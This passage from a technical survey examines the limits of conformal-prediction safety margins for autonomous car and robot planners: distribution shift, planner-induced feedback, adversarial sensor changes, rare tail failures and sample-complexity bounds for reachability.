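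Rahaman and colleagues simulated a car and two moving obstacles in ten environments, five of which were not used to train the diffusion model. When the car planned only once, it collided often with a fixed margin and sometimes with synthetic errors but no extra margin. The extra margin kept coverage at the 90% target and safety nearly perfect in all ten environments. Generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors raised the planning time from 42 milliseconds to as much as half a second. They consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulated car's time step was only an eighth of a second.

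A planner can also avoid unfamiliar situations. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) encloses most of the calibration data in an ellipsoid in the world model's compressed space and requires every predicted state to stay inside it, with a margin for prediction errors. This method cannot detect changes that don't appear in the images, such as worn brakes.

### When the planner changes the data

The planner's behaviour can also make the calibration data outdated. If a car gives pedestrians more room, they may step into the road more readily, and the prediction errors used to set the car's safety margin would no longer reflect how they behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because updating the policy to fit new data changes the data again.

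One approach is to recalibrate until the margin stops changing. Suppose recalibrating with a margin of $m$ metres gives a new margin of $0.6 + 0.3m$. Starting from zero, the margin becomes 0.6, 0.78 and 0.83 m and settles near 0.86 m. It settles because the factor 0.3 is below 1; with a factor of 1.2, the margin would grow without limit. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a stable margin of this kind. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), existing work on repeated calibration proves that the process converges under a condition of this kind, but not that each margin along the way is valid.

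*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* instead adds an allowance to the margin at each policy update. If the old margin is 80 cm and the new policy can change any error by at most 10 cm, a margin of 90 cm is valid. The designer needs a reliable limit on that change, which is hard to obtain for human behaviour.

The same circularity would arise if JEPA-Shield were calibrated on its own selected plans, because a new margin would change which plans pass the shield and therefore the errors of the selected plans. Chang and Ahmed's certificate avoids this as long as the correction only labels the chosen trajectory. If the car rejected uncertified trajectories and drove another instead, that fallback would have to be part of the procedure from the start.

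### Altered sensor input

An attacker can create unfamiliar cases on purpose. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that changes too small for a person to notice can sharply reduce the coverage of a classifier's prediction sets. Robust versions of conformal prediction restore the guarantee by enlarging the sets to cover the worst change up to a stated size.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, alter the calibration data as well. They find that stronger alterations during calibration change coverage in a predictable direction, and a suitable strength keeps coverage near the target for a range of later attacks. Training the model on altered inputs also makes the prediction sets smaller. These methods don't cover attacks stronger than the designer allowed for. An attack on JEPA-Shield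 could also hide an obstacle from the network that maps unsafe areas, and a wider motion tube would not reveal it.

### Rare outcomes outside the tube

A conformal margin can miss a serious failure even when every assumption holds, because it does not depend on how large the errors above it are. In the example with 99 errors, four are above the margin, which is 18 cm whether the largest error is 20 cm or 20 m.

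Suppose 98% of a car's runs through a bend end in its lane and 2% end in a ditch. About two of the 99 calibration runs would end in the ditch, with errors among the four largest. A narrow tube around the lane could then be a valid 95% tube without coming near the ditch. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) identifies this weakness in methods that estimate reachable sets from samples. Such methods can bound the probability of the outcomes they miss, but not how far away those outcomes are. A worst-case reachable set like SaGe-MP's would include the ditch if the assumed disturbances could push the car there.

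Liu and colleagues then ask how many samples it would take to find every part of the reachable set to within a distance $r$. They consider starts in a region about as large as a ball of radius $R$, without thin spikes, and dynamics that stretch small differences by a factor of at most $e^{LT}$ over the run. For any estimation method there is a system of this kind on which it fails with probability above $\delta$, unless the number of independent samples is at least

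$$\frac12\left(\frac{R\,e^{LT}}{2r}\right)^{n}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta},$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables. For $R = 1$, $r = 0.1$, $LT = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 210 samples with two state variables, 7.3 million with six and 46 trillion with 12. Doubling the length of the run multiplies the six-variable figure by about 400.

The bound describes a worst case, and many real systems are easier. It also does not cover methods that use earlier samples to choose new ones. In tests on a simulated robot arm, using such a method to search for extreme outcomes helped, but it did not remove the effect of dimension. At the measured rates, halving the error with random sampling takes about 12 times as many samples for a two-link arm and 65 times as many for a four-link arm. With the targeted search, it takes about 7 and 23 times as many.
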